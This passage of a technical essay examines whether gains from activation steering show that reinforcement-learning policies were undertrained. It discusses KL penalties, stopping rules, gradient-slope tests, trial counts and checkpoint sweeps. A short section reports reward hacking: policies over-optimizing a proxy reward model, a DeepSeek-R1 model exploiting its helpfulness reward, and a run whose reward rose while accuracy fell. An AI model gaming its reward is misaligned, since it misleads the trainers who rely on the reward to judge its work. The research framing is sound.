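| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
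| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 18% |

The 73% policy's reward has a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, so raising $1/\beta$ from 1 to 1.1 would add about two percentage points. The smaller gains on the π0.5 robot policies are about that size. A vector that had the same effect as relaxing the penalty by a tenth could produce such a gain even if the policy were perfectly optimised.

Measuring the penalised objective distinguishes this case from a real shortfall. At $\beta = 1$, the 73% policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model, so it scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. The 88% policy has a divergence of 0.33, so it scores 0.55. A vector that took the policy from 73% to 88% would therefore raise the reward but lower the objective. If steering raises the objective on the training inputs by more than chance, the policy had not reached the optimum, because no vector can improve on the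 objective there.

To make this measurement, one samples answers from the steered policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the steered policy's probability for each answer to the reference model's. A real network may be unable to reach the optimum in the formula, but training could have reached the steered policy if the steered layer has a bias term, because adding a fixed vector acts like changing that bias.

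We can also work backwards from the success rates to check whether a penalty is a plausible explanation. On ManiSkill, reinforcement learning took π0.5 from 42.2% to 89.1%. According to the formula, a penalty would stop it there if $\beta$ were about 0.41. With a much smaller $\beta$, a converged policy would have succeeded nearly every time. This is only a rough check, because 42.2% is an average over many situations. If the reference model almost never succeeds in some of them, even a small penalty can keep success there low, as the last row of the table shows. Doing the calculation task by task is better.

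GRPO also needs a correction because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is about 0.5 at most, so dividing by it at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The policy therefore moves further from the reference model than the table suggests. Recipes without a penalty don't need this correction. Yuan and colleagues, for example, set $\beta$ to zero, so a KL penalty could not explain a steering gain on their models.

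### Stopping early to do better on new data

Ending a run early has much the same effect as a penalty. Trainers usually decide when to stop by measuring the error on validation data that the optimiser never uses. Under the usual rule, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes, they check this error after each pass through the training set and stop once it has failed to fall by more than some small amount for a set number of passes, called the patience.

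Waiting longer before stopping training takes more compute and usually improves performance only a little. In *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998), Lutz Prechelt compared stopping rules using 1,296 training runs on small networks and found that slower rules improved performance on new data by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. A fast stopping rule therefore tends to leave a policy slightly undertrained.

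Another reason to stop training early is that a network eventually starts to fit any noise in its training data. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyses a simplified model in which error on new data reaches a minimum and then rises, while training error keeps falling. In this model, stopping at that minimum works almost as well as the best possible penalty on the size of the weights. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, early stopping matters most when labels are noisy and tends to help little when they are clean and the classes are truly separable.

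A patience rule can also stop training too soon. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that monitors a training run and changes its settings. In one run with the small language model Qwen3-4B, performance rose, stayed level for a long time, and then rose again after the agents intervened. A rule with a short patience window would have ended that run on the plateau. However, the later improvement came with changes to the training, so it does not show that the policy was undertrained on the plateau.

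*SCOPE* (2026), a method in which language models generate tasks for themselves, is a clearer case of undertraining. Its main experiments stopped after three rounds, with an average benchmark score of 43.1. Three more rounds with identical settings raised the average to 44.8, although the improvement per round shrank from 1.2 points in the third to 0.4 in the sixth. If steering the third-round model had added 1.7 points, the most likely explanation would have been that the training run was short.

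### When more reward makes the policy worse

Trainers have another reason to stop when the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. In 2022, language models mostly learned from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too far for such a reward. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then trained policies on a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

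As training went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score has risen by $b\,d^*$. If the formula still holds further out, the whole improvement is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

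A KL penalty only made the gold score level off sooner. At a given divergence, the score was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may depend on their settings.

A steering gain can indicate overtraining if the policy has passed its peak gold score. A vector that moves such a policy back toward the initial policy may raise the gold score while lowering the proxy reward. If the policy stopped before the peak, a vector that moves it further in the direction of training could raise both. Measuring both scores with and without the vector is usually enough to tell these cases apart.

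More recent work ties the best stopping point to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the trainers allow. Beyond about $\log M$, a larger $K$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 2.3. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the results. So trainers with little preference data are right to keep a policy close to where it started, even if the reward model's score is still climbing.

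Reward models still cause trouble in systems that mostly use checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model learned to exploit the helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning. Checkable rewards do not entirely remove the problem. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

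### When to end a language-model run

With checkable rewards, performance on new problems often levels off long before the training reward does. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on validation problems stayed at about 72%. A steering gain on the training problems at epoch 5 would be easy to explain, because 15 more epochs of the same training also improved performance on those problems.

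The best stopping point depends on what the trainers want. Yuan and colleagues compared three lengths of run for a variant of the policy gradient that gives correct answers less weight (percentages of problems solved):

| Length of run | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
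| 5 epochs | 74.0 | 96.6 | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 75.6 | 96.0 | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5 | 94.4 | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |

A team that cares about pass@256 would stop at five epochs and give up 2.2 to 2.9 points of pass@1. If another researcher then steered that checkpoint and gained two points of pass@1, the steering vector would only recover what the team had chosen to give up.

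Trainers also stop runs that are going well because they fear a sudden collapse. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly in models from two families. This happened under GRPO and four related methods, two of which included a penalty like the KL penalty. Their proposed warning signal, based on how similar the updates from different sampled answers have become, crossed its threshold well before accuracy fell. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that collapse consistently came with a sharp rise in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs. A team that saw either sign could reasonably release an earlier checkpoint whose reward was still improving.

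In stable runs, a fitted curve can show how much improvement was left. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$ by

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The share of the total gain still to come at any point is

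$$\frac{1}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}.$$

Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 40%, has a ceiling of 61% and a steepness of 1, and stops at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. It has reached 56.8%, with a fifth of the gain still to come. Doubling the compute would add 1.9 points, about the same as a two-point steering gain. Such a steering gain could be useful to know about, but it would not show that anything had gone wrong in training.

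The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A policy can therefore have nothing more to gain from the same training and still be nine points below what the same network would reach under a slightly different recipe. A steering gain on such a policy would point to a limit of the recipe, and it would be wrong to call the policy undertrained.

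*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, at its fixed compute budgets, most reinforcement learning runs covered only the early part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise places the plateau far beyond what most runs with limited compute can reach. It found that extrapolating to up to twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

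There may be no such curve to fit for robots and games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single law of this kind held throughout training in Craftax, a survival game, and argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. A curve taken from language models is therefore weak evidence about how much a robot policy had left to learn.

### Checkpoints chosen at the validation peak

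Trainers often save many checkpoints and release the one with the best validation score, which is partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Comparing a steered policy's score on new data with that recorded peak would hide a real gain of the same size. Choosing the steering strength on the validation data has the opposite effect and exaggerates the gain. Testing the policy with and without steering on fresh data avoids both biases.

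If the gain survives on fresh data, its meaning depends on which score rose. A gain in training reward means little, because the trainers stopped before the training reward had finished rising. A gain in the score they used to choose the checkpoint is more informative. If the run continued well past that score's peak, neither less nor more of the same training would have produced the gain, so steering gives a better policy than any the run passed through. The optimiser may still have worked properly, since it did raise the training reward. The problem may be in the data or the reward, and the vector may be correcting something that the policy learned too specifically from its training problems.

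Telling these cases apart requires records that a final set of weights does not include:

| Record to ask for | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The exact reward, with any extra terms and the rule for reading answers | Whether the test and the training had the same goal |
| The training tasks and sampling settings | Whether the gain also appears under training conditions |
| β, the reference model and the KL divergence over time | Whether a penalty could explain the gain |
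| Training reward and validation score over time | Whether the run ended while rising, on a plateau or past a peak |
| The stopping rule and the score used to choose the checkpoint | Whether the trainers stopped by design or ran out of budget |
| Entropy and response length over time | Whether the run was close to collapse |
| Checkpoints from before and after the chosen one | Whether more or less training would have given the same gain |

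Some developers publish much of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, includes curves for reward, KL divergence and response length, with separate reward curves for mathematics, code and other areas. The overall reward of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose steadily throughout the run, so a modest steering gain on that reward would be unsurprising. Without such records, an outsider can still measure the reward and the KL divergence with and without steering, given the weights, the reference model and the reward. Those measurements are enough to test for a different goal and, if the developer discloses β, for the effect of a penalty, but they cannot show why the run ended when it did.

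## Read the slope and shape of the response to steering strength

The full curve of reward against steering strength is more informative than the gain at the best strength, which is all that most studies report. In many networks, steering moves the policy through the same weight space that the optimiser searched, so a policy that has converged can produce only certain curves.

### Steering as a change of bias

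A typical layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that steering at such a layer only changes the bias:

$$h = Wx + b + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v).$$

The steered network is exactly the one that training would have produced by moving the bias to $b + \alpha v$ and leaving every other weight alone. A vector added after the layer's nonlinearity comes to the same thing if a single linear layer reads the result. With $W'$ and $b'$ as that next layer's matrix and bias,

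$$W'(h + \alpha v) + b' = W'h + (b' + \alpha W'v).$$

Matching a steering vector to a bias takes more care in the residual stream of a language model, because many later layers take the stream as input. The matching bias is the one in the last linear map that writes to the stream before the steering point. A bias deeper inside the block has a different effect. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that training such a bias gives different gradients from training a steering vector, because a nonlinearity lies between that bias and the stream. A bias also acts at every token position, so steering only the last token, as some experiments do, is not equivalent to changing a bias.

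### What the curve shows near zero

Let $J(\alpha)$ be the expected reward of the policy at steering strength $\alpha$. For small strengths,

$$J(\alpha) \approx J(0) + g\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\alpha^2, \qquad g = v^\top \nabla_b J, \qquad \kappa = v^\top H v,$$

where $\nabla_b J$ is the gradient with respect to the bias and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the slope $g$ is zero for every vector, wherever the vector came from. A single vector with a reliably non-zero slope therefore proves that training had not reached a stationary point. A negative slope would do as well, since one could steer the other way. But a zero slope along one vector leaves thousands of other directions untested.

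Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that weak steering cannot lower a perfectly trained model's loss, which is an example of this rule. The linear term is zero because the activations in their simplified model are themselves trained parameters.

| Reward close to zero strength | Reward at larger strength | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises on one side, falls on the other | Peaks, then falls | Training stopped short of a stationary point |
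| Rises on both sides | Any | A saddle point, where some directions lead up and others down, or a minimum |
| Flat | Rises | A plateau, with better behaviour further along |
| Falls on both sides | Rises above the starting level | A barrier on this line, with a better region beyond it |
| Falls on both sides | Stays below the starting level | No sign of a shortfall in this direction |

To measure slope and curvature, one can run the policy at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ as well as unsteered. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, used this method to classify points in a policy's parameter space:

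$$g \approx \frac{J(\alpha) - J(-\alpha)}{2\alpha}, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{J(\alpha) + J(-\alpha) - 2J(0)}{\alpha^2}.$$

They tried many random directions on policies with hundreds of parameters, and warn that in larger networks these would probably miss the useful ones. A steering vector that already gives a gain avoids this problem because it is already a promising direction. *VSPO* (2026), a method for training language models toward a chosen behaviour, also samples strengths symmetrically, from −0.3 to 0.3, to compare rewards around the current policy.

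The slope $g$ and curvature $\kappa$ also predict the size of the gain. If $\kappa$ is negative, the quadratic peaks at $\alpha = g/|\kappa|$ with a gain of $g^2/(2|\kappa|)$. For example, with a slope of 4 percentage points per unit of strength and a curvature of −4, the peak is at a strength of 1 and the gain is 2 points. If the measured gain were 10 points, the slope at zero would explain only a small part of it, and most would have to come from a better region further out.

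The size of the slope helps distinguish undertraining from a plateau. Plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the bias by $\eta g$ per step along a unit vector, where $g$ is the slope. With a slope of 0.04 and a learning rate of 0.001, moving one unit takes about 25,000 steps if the slope stays the same. With a slope ten thousand times smaller, it takes 250 million steps, so the policy is effectively on a plateau. Real optimisers rescale their steps, so these numbers are only a guide.

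A small non-zero slope at the end of training is normal. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) explains that with practical step sizes, gradient descent often cannot settle at a sharply curved stationary point, although the loss still falls in the long run. If the bias jumps back and forth across a peak, the slope along the vector should change sign from one checkpoint to the next. A slope that keeps the same sign over several neighbouring checkpoints is better evidence of undertraining.

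### A dip before the rise

Ahmed and colleagues give an example of a barrier. Their agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid, and two other corners hold rewards, one larger than the other. They computed the policy gradient exactly, so sampling noise played no part, but about 25% of randomly initialised policies still ended with the smaller reward. Around such a solution, the gradient was negligible and no sampled direction improved the objective. Along the straight line from there to the best policy, reward fell sharply and then recovered. A steering vector pointing along that line would lower reward at low strength and raise it at high strength.

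An optimiser can face such a valley without being trapped, because training need not follow a straight line. Ahmed and colleagues found that when they made the policies at both ends more random, a smooth path replaced the valley, and in some cases reward rose all the way along it. Image classifiers also get past such barriers during ordinary training. According to *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), soon after training starts, a barrier appears on the straight line between the current network and the final one, but training still reaches the final network.

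In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested whether loss barriers on the line from a network's initial weights to its final weights indicate how well training went, and found that they don't do so reliably. Training an image classifier on less data removed or lowered the barriers but reduced accuracy, while using a deeper network raised the barriers in individual layers and improved accuracy. In some runs, they restarted training from the weights at the top of a barrier, and the resulting networks were more accurate than those trained from scratch.

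Steering along one vector explores even less than these experiments do, since it changes one bias and freezes everything else. A path around the dip could involve changing any of the other weights. Calling the policy a local optimum would require showing that the gradient is close to zero in all the trained weights and that small changes in many directions lower the reward.

The dip must also be larger than noise. When Oh and colleagues steered the base robot policy on LIBERO-Object, success fell by 0.2 points at the lowest steering strength before it rose. If each score comes from 500 episodes, as the 0.2-point steps between scores suggest, that dip reflects one additional failed episode.

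### Conditions for the inference

The slope test works only if $J$ is the quantity that training optimised. If $J$ instead measures how strongly the output expresses the target concept, it would show a slope even in a fully trained model. In the perfectly trained model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, words belonging to the concept become more likely as soon as the steering strength rises above zero, although the training loss has no slope at zero. Xu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Near zero, the log-odds of an answer that expressed the concept over one that expressed its opposite rose roughly linearly with strength, while the models' ability to give any coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero and declined on both sides.

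$J$ must include any KL penalty used in training and cover the same mix of tasks. The training gradient is an average over tasks, so at a stationary point positive slopes on some tasks can cancel negative slopes on others. Testing only the tasks with positive slopes would show a steering gain even if the policy had nothing left to gain on the full training mix.

The vector must also correspond to a bias that training could change, but many language models have no suitable bias. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names Llama and Gemma among the models that leave out bias terms. A model can also have biases that training never changed. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, normally adjusts only the weight matrices, so a policy trained with it need not be stationary with respect to its biases. In either case, a steering gain shows only that a better policy exists in a larger family,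 one with an adjustable bias where the vector is added. That larger family can be powerful, since *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) came close to full fine-tuning in some settings by training only added biases.

Some models, such as Qwen2, are in between. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of technical reports on language models, lists biases on the attention queries, keys and values as the difference between Qwen2's code and Llama's. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, with weights that add up to one, so a bias on the values passes through unchanged and adds a constant vector to the residual stream. Training can therefore make a Qwen2 model add some constant vectors but not all. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Qwen3 dropped these biases.

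A network without explicit biases can learn to imitate them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B a few tokens, including the first, have extremely large activations, and attention to them adds nearly the same vector at every position. If a direction $u$ in a layer's input always has the same value $c$, changing $W$ by $\alpha v u^\top / c$ has exactly the same effect as steering. If that value varies a little, the match is approximate, and a slope along $v$ is only suggestive evidence about the trained weights. Anyone with the weights and the training reward can settle the question by estimating the gradient with respect to the trained parameters.

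Steering that depends on the situation weakens the inference in another way. Let $d$ be the amount by which a small push along $v$ would change expected reward at one step, and let the strength $\alpha$ vary from step to step. The average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha d] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha]\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \text{Cov}(\alpha, d).$$

At a stationary point of the bias, $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is zero, but the covariance can still be positive if the controller steers more strongly when steering helps. A constant bias cannot do this, and the rest of the network may or may not be able to learn it. Oh and colleagues used this kind of steering on RL-trained robot policies, so the gains they measured are weaker evidence of unfinished training than equal gains from a constant vector would be.

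### Policy Gradient Steering

A researcher can also compute the steering vector from the gradient, which makes the link to training direct. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, developed such a method to give a finished policy a new preference, such as favouring one of two equally good routes. The method has four steps:

1. Collect some attempts and score them with a reward for the desired behaviour.
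2. For each action, compute the return $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that action onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Subtract a baseline $B_t$, such as the average return.
3. Find the change in the activations that would make the action more likely, weight it by that difference, and average over all actions:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t\,(G_t - B_t)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

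4. Choose the strength from a budget $\varepsilon$ for the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered action probabilities:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}.$$

The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for actions that another policy chose, and is 1 when the attempts come from the policy itself. The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how quickly the action probabilities change with the activations.

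$v$ is the ordinary policy gradient with respect to a constant added to the activations. With the original training reward, $v$ should be zero at a stationary point. A non-zero $v$ would be evidence that training under the original conditions was unfinished, and weak steering along it should raise the objective by about $\alpha\|v\|^2$. An estimate from a finite batch is never exactly zero, so a non-zero length isn't enough to show that $v$ itself is non-zero. The dot product of estimates from two separate batches, $\hat v_1 \cdot \hat v_2$, avoids this problem because the noise in it averages out to zero.

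Poupart and colleagues did not run that test. They first tried their method on a small gridworld with an upper and a lower route to the goal. The policy had learned only to reach the goal, and they then tried to steer it toward one route. They compared their vector with a difference of averages and with two other methods based on activations, COAST, which builds a filter from the activations of successful and failed attempts, and K-Steer, which follows the gradient of a classifier trained on activations.

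| Method | Takes top route when steered to the top | Takes bottom route when steered to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The methods based on activations failed because the network receives the same input at the square where the routes split, so its activations are the same whichever way it then goes. The difference between the two groups is exactly zero at that point, and any difference comes from squares further along, where the route is already settled. The policy gradient compares the actions themselves, so it worked even with one example of each route. Failure to find a gain with a difference of averages is therefore poor evidence that the slope is zero in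 every direction.

The method also worked on larger policies. Maia-1500 is a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a particular rating. Poupart and colleagues fitted vectors for three kinds of tactic, using 40 puzzles for each. On new puzzles, the vectors raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.40 on average, making it about 1.5 times as likely. Fine-tuning raised it by 0.38 and required storing 663,552 numbers, compared with 1,152 for the vectors. Fine-tuning did better than the vectors on another version of Maia, however. In simulated football, a vector for passing raised one team's completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, while the team completed only 5.6 with a random vector that had about the same effect on action probabilities.

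None of these gains shows undertraining, because the vectors pursued goals that the original training had not rewarded. One football experiment comes closer to showing it. Poupart and colleagues fitted a vector to improve the score against a particular opponent, and the average goal difference went from −1.0 to +0.2. If each average comes from five matches, as in their other football tests, the improvement is about 1.8 standard errors. In matches against an unsteered copy of the same team, the average fell from +0.2 to −0.4.

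### How many trials it takes

Small slopes are expensive to measure from success rates. Suppose steering raises success from 60% to 61%. To make that difference two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.5 points. Each trial has a variance of about 0.24, so with separate trials for the steered and unsteered policies,

$$n = \frac{0.24 + 0.24}{0.005^2} = 19{,}200 \text{ trials per arm}.$$

Even then, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a formula that gives a sample size of about 37,700 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

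Pairing reduces the sample size needed. If steering changes the outcome in 5% of pairs, the variance of the difference is about 0.05, and 2,000 pairs are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. Language models usually benefit less from pairing, because their answers to the same question vary from one sample to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that pairing by question typically gives a variance close to that of a single model's score. At that variance, the comparison here needs 9,600 questions, half as many as without pairing.

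One can average several answers to each question in a fixed set. Wang estimates that, on the 164 problems of the coding test HumanEval, pairing reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Steering in both directions also reduces the number of trials needed. If the curve is straight near zero, the gap between $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is twice the gap between $+\alpha$ and no steering, so detecting it takes a quarter as many trials. Curvature is harder to measure, which is one reason to distrust a small dip. The combination $J(\alpha) + J(-\alpha) - 2J(0)$ has six times the variance of a single success rate, so detecting a one-point value takes 57,600 independent trials at each of the three strengths.

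A gradient estimate needs only attempts from the unsteered policy. For each attempt, let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let $p$ be the success rate, and add up how much a push along $v$ would raise the log-probability of each action taken:

$$S = \sum_t v^\top \nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The average of $(R - p)S$ is the slope $g$. If success has little to do with the size of $S$, the variance of this product is about $p(1-p)\,\text{Var}(S)$. For weak steering, the KL divergence $D$ between whole unsteered and steered attempts is about $\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(S)/2$. Setting the slope equal to two standard errors then gives

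$$n \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)\,D}{(\alpha g)^2}.$$

For a one-point gain at a success rate of 60%, that comes to about $19{,}200 \times D$ attempts.

| Comparison | Needed for a one-point gain at two standard errors |
|---|---|
| Steered against unsteered, independent trials | 19,200 per arm |
| Same questions, typical for language models | 9,600 pairs |
| $+\alpha$ against $-\alpha$, independent trials | 4,800 per arm |
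| Paired trials, steering changes 5% of outcomes | 2,000 pairs |
| Gradient estimate, $D = 0.1$ | 1,920 attempts |

Paired trials are a better choice than the gradient estimate on long tasks, because $D$ adds up over actions. In a robot episode of 100 actions, each with a divergence of 0.1, $D$ is 10 and the estimate needs about 192,000 attempts.

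## Check whether the gain shrinks as training goes on

The slope at one checkpoint only predicts the effect of more training. A more direct test is to train for longer. If the vector pushes the policy along a path the optimiser was already following, further training should bring the unsteered policy up to the steered score, and steering should then add little.

### How to run a checkpoint sweep

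The test needs several checkpoints from one run and enough compute to continue that run.

1. Save the optimiser's internal state along with the weights, so that training can resume as if it had never stopped.
2. At each checkpoint, try both the original vector and one fitted afresh. A direction that changed the policy in one way at step 100 may do something else at step 1,000.
3. Choose the steering strength on one set of problems and measure the gain on another, with the same problems at every checkpoint.
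4. Resume training from the last checkpoint with the same data, reward and learning rate, and repeat the measurement at intervals.

The steering gain is hard to interpret without the unsteered score:

| Steering gain | Unsteered score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Rises to the earlier steered score | Undertraining, and the vector anticipated what training would do |
| Shrinks | Rises well past the earlier steered score | Undertraining, partly in directions the vector does not cover |
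| Persists | Rises | Training improves the policy in other ways and leaves this one unused |
| Persists | Stays flat | A plateau, a local optimum or a change that training cannot make |
| Shrinks | Stays flat or falls | The vector no longer fits the policy, or training is doing damage |

A gain in percentage points can shrink because the policy has fewer failures left to fix, so it helps to calculate the share of failures that steering removes. Chance alone will also usually produce a small gain on the problems used to search for the best steering strength, because the search includes zero strength, so its best score can't fall below the unsteered score.

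Oh and colleagues found that steering helped robot policies much more before reinforcement learning than after it, which looks like the pattern in the first row of the table. But they steered the two sets of policies in different ways, so the gains are not comparable. They also did not train the policies for longer to see whether the remaining gains would disappear.

### Steering one run at steps 0, 20 and 100

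In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) come closest to a full checkpoint sweep. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 6,400 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. An empty thinking block in the prompt led the model to answer without first reasoning at length. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain the gains.

They steered by shifting the model's weights. This differs from adding a vector to its activations, but the logic of the test is the same. To find the direction, they let the untrained model answer problems and computed, for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the gradient $G = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before reinforcement learning. They then formed the Fisher matrix

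$$F_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[G\,G^\top\right].$$

Moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, v^\top F_0\, v$. A small step of a given size therefore changes the outputs most when it follows $u_0$, the leading eigenvector of $F_0$. Finding $u_0$ doesn't require correct answers or rewards. About 0.001% of the parameters account for half of its squared length.

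This calculation doesn't guarantee that moving along $u_0$ improves the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, moving one way along it makes words such as "wait" and "but" more likely and delays the model's final answer, which helped. In another small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, moving the other way, toward shorter and better formatted answers, raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

The steering strength did depend on reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues defined one unit as the distance that one of their three training runs had moved along $u_0$ by step 40. Shifting the untrained model by one unit raised its accuracy on 1,024 development problems from 45.5% to 59.6% (14.0 points before rounding) and made its responses about four times as long. On 512 held-out problems, the same shift raised accuracy by 13.8 points (95% confidence interval 11.1 to 16.4). Shifting by two units lowered accuracy to 36.7%,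 because 60% of responses hit the length limit. Shifting the model in random directions had almost no effect.

They repeated the search over strengths at steps 20 and 100. For the run that set the unit, the results on the development problems were:

| Training step | Accuracy without steering | Mean response length (tokens) | Distance moved along $u_0$ | Best gain from steering along $u_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
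| 0 | 45.5% | 585 | 0 | 14.0 points |
| 10 | 53.4% | 991 | 0.24 | – |
| 20 | 66.6% | 2,449 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 40 | 70.2% | 2,429 | 1.00 | – |
| 60 | 71.9% | 2,532 | 1.12 | – |
| 100 | 74.5% | 2,505 | 1.15 | 0 |

Averaged over the three runs, the best gain at step 20 was about 1 point, which is small enough to be noise. Having fewer failures left to fix doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because steering removed about a quarter of the failures at step 0 and only about 3% of them at step 20.

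The gain at step 0 therefore looks like a case of undertraining. After 20 steps of ordinary training, the model had passed the steered score, and steering it added little. But accuracy rose another 7.9 points over the next 80 steps, from 66.6% to 74.5%, so the lack of a steering gain at step 20 did not mean that training had converged. A steering gain that shrinks as training continues is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint was undertrained, but the absence of a gain shows only that steering in this one direction no longer helps.

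The same caution applies at step 100. Lin and colleagues recomputed the leading direction for that checkpoint and tried a direction built to control response length. Neither helped by more than about half a point. But accuracy had risen by two points over the previous 20 steps, so more training may well have raised it further.

### The part of the improvement that steering missed

To see where the rest of the improvement came from, Lin and colleagues split the change in the weights after 40 steps into two parts. The first lies in a space of six dimensions, which they built from the three leading Fisher directions on each half of the development problems. The second is everything at right angles to that space. They added each part to the untrained model separately and then added both together. Averaged over the three runs, accuracy on the held-out problems was:

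| What they added to the untrained model | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | – | about 580 |
| One unit along $u_0$ | 57.8% | 13.8 | 2,465 |
| The six-dimensional part | 59.7% | 15.7 | 2,347–3,626 |
| The remainder | 51.5% | 7.5 | 699–970 |
| Both parts | 69.7% | 25.7 | 2,397–3,032 |
| Full training for 40 steps | 70.4% | 26.4 | 2,395–2,964 |

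The six-dimensional part accounts for about 60% of the improvement and nearly all of the extra length. Moving a single unit along $u_0$ gives most of that effect. The remainder is spread thinly over hundreds of millions of weights, so searching along a few prominent directions would not find it. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with a remainder from training on shuffled rewards, accuracy was 4.7 to 7.2 points lower than with the six-dimensional part alone. The real remainder therefore helps because of what the model learned from the rewards.

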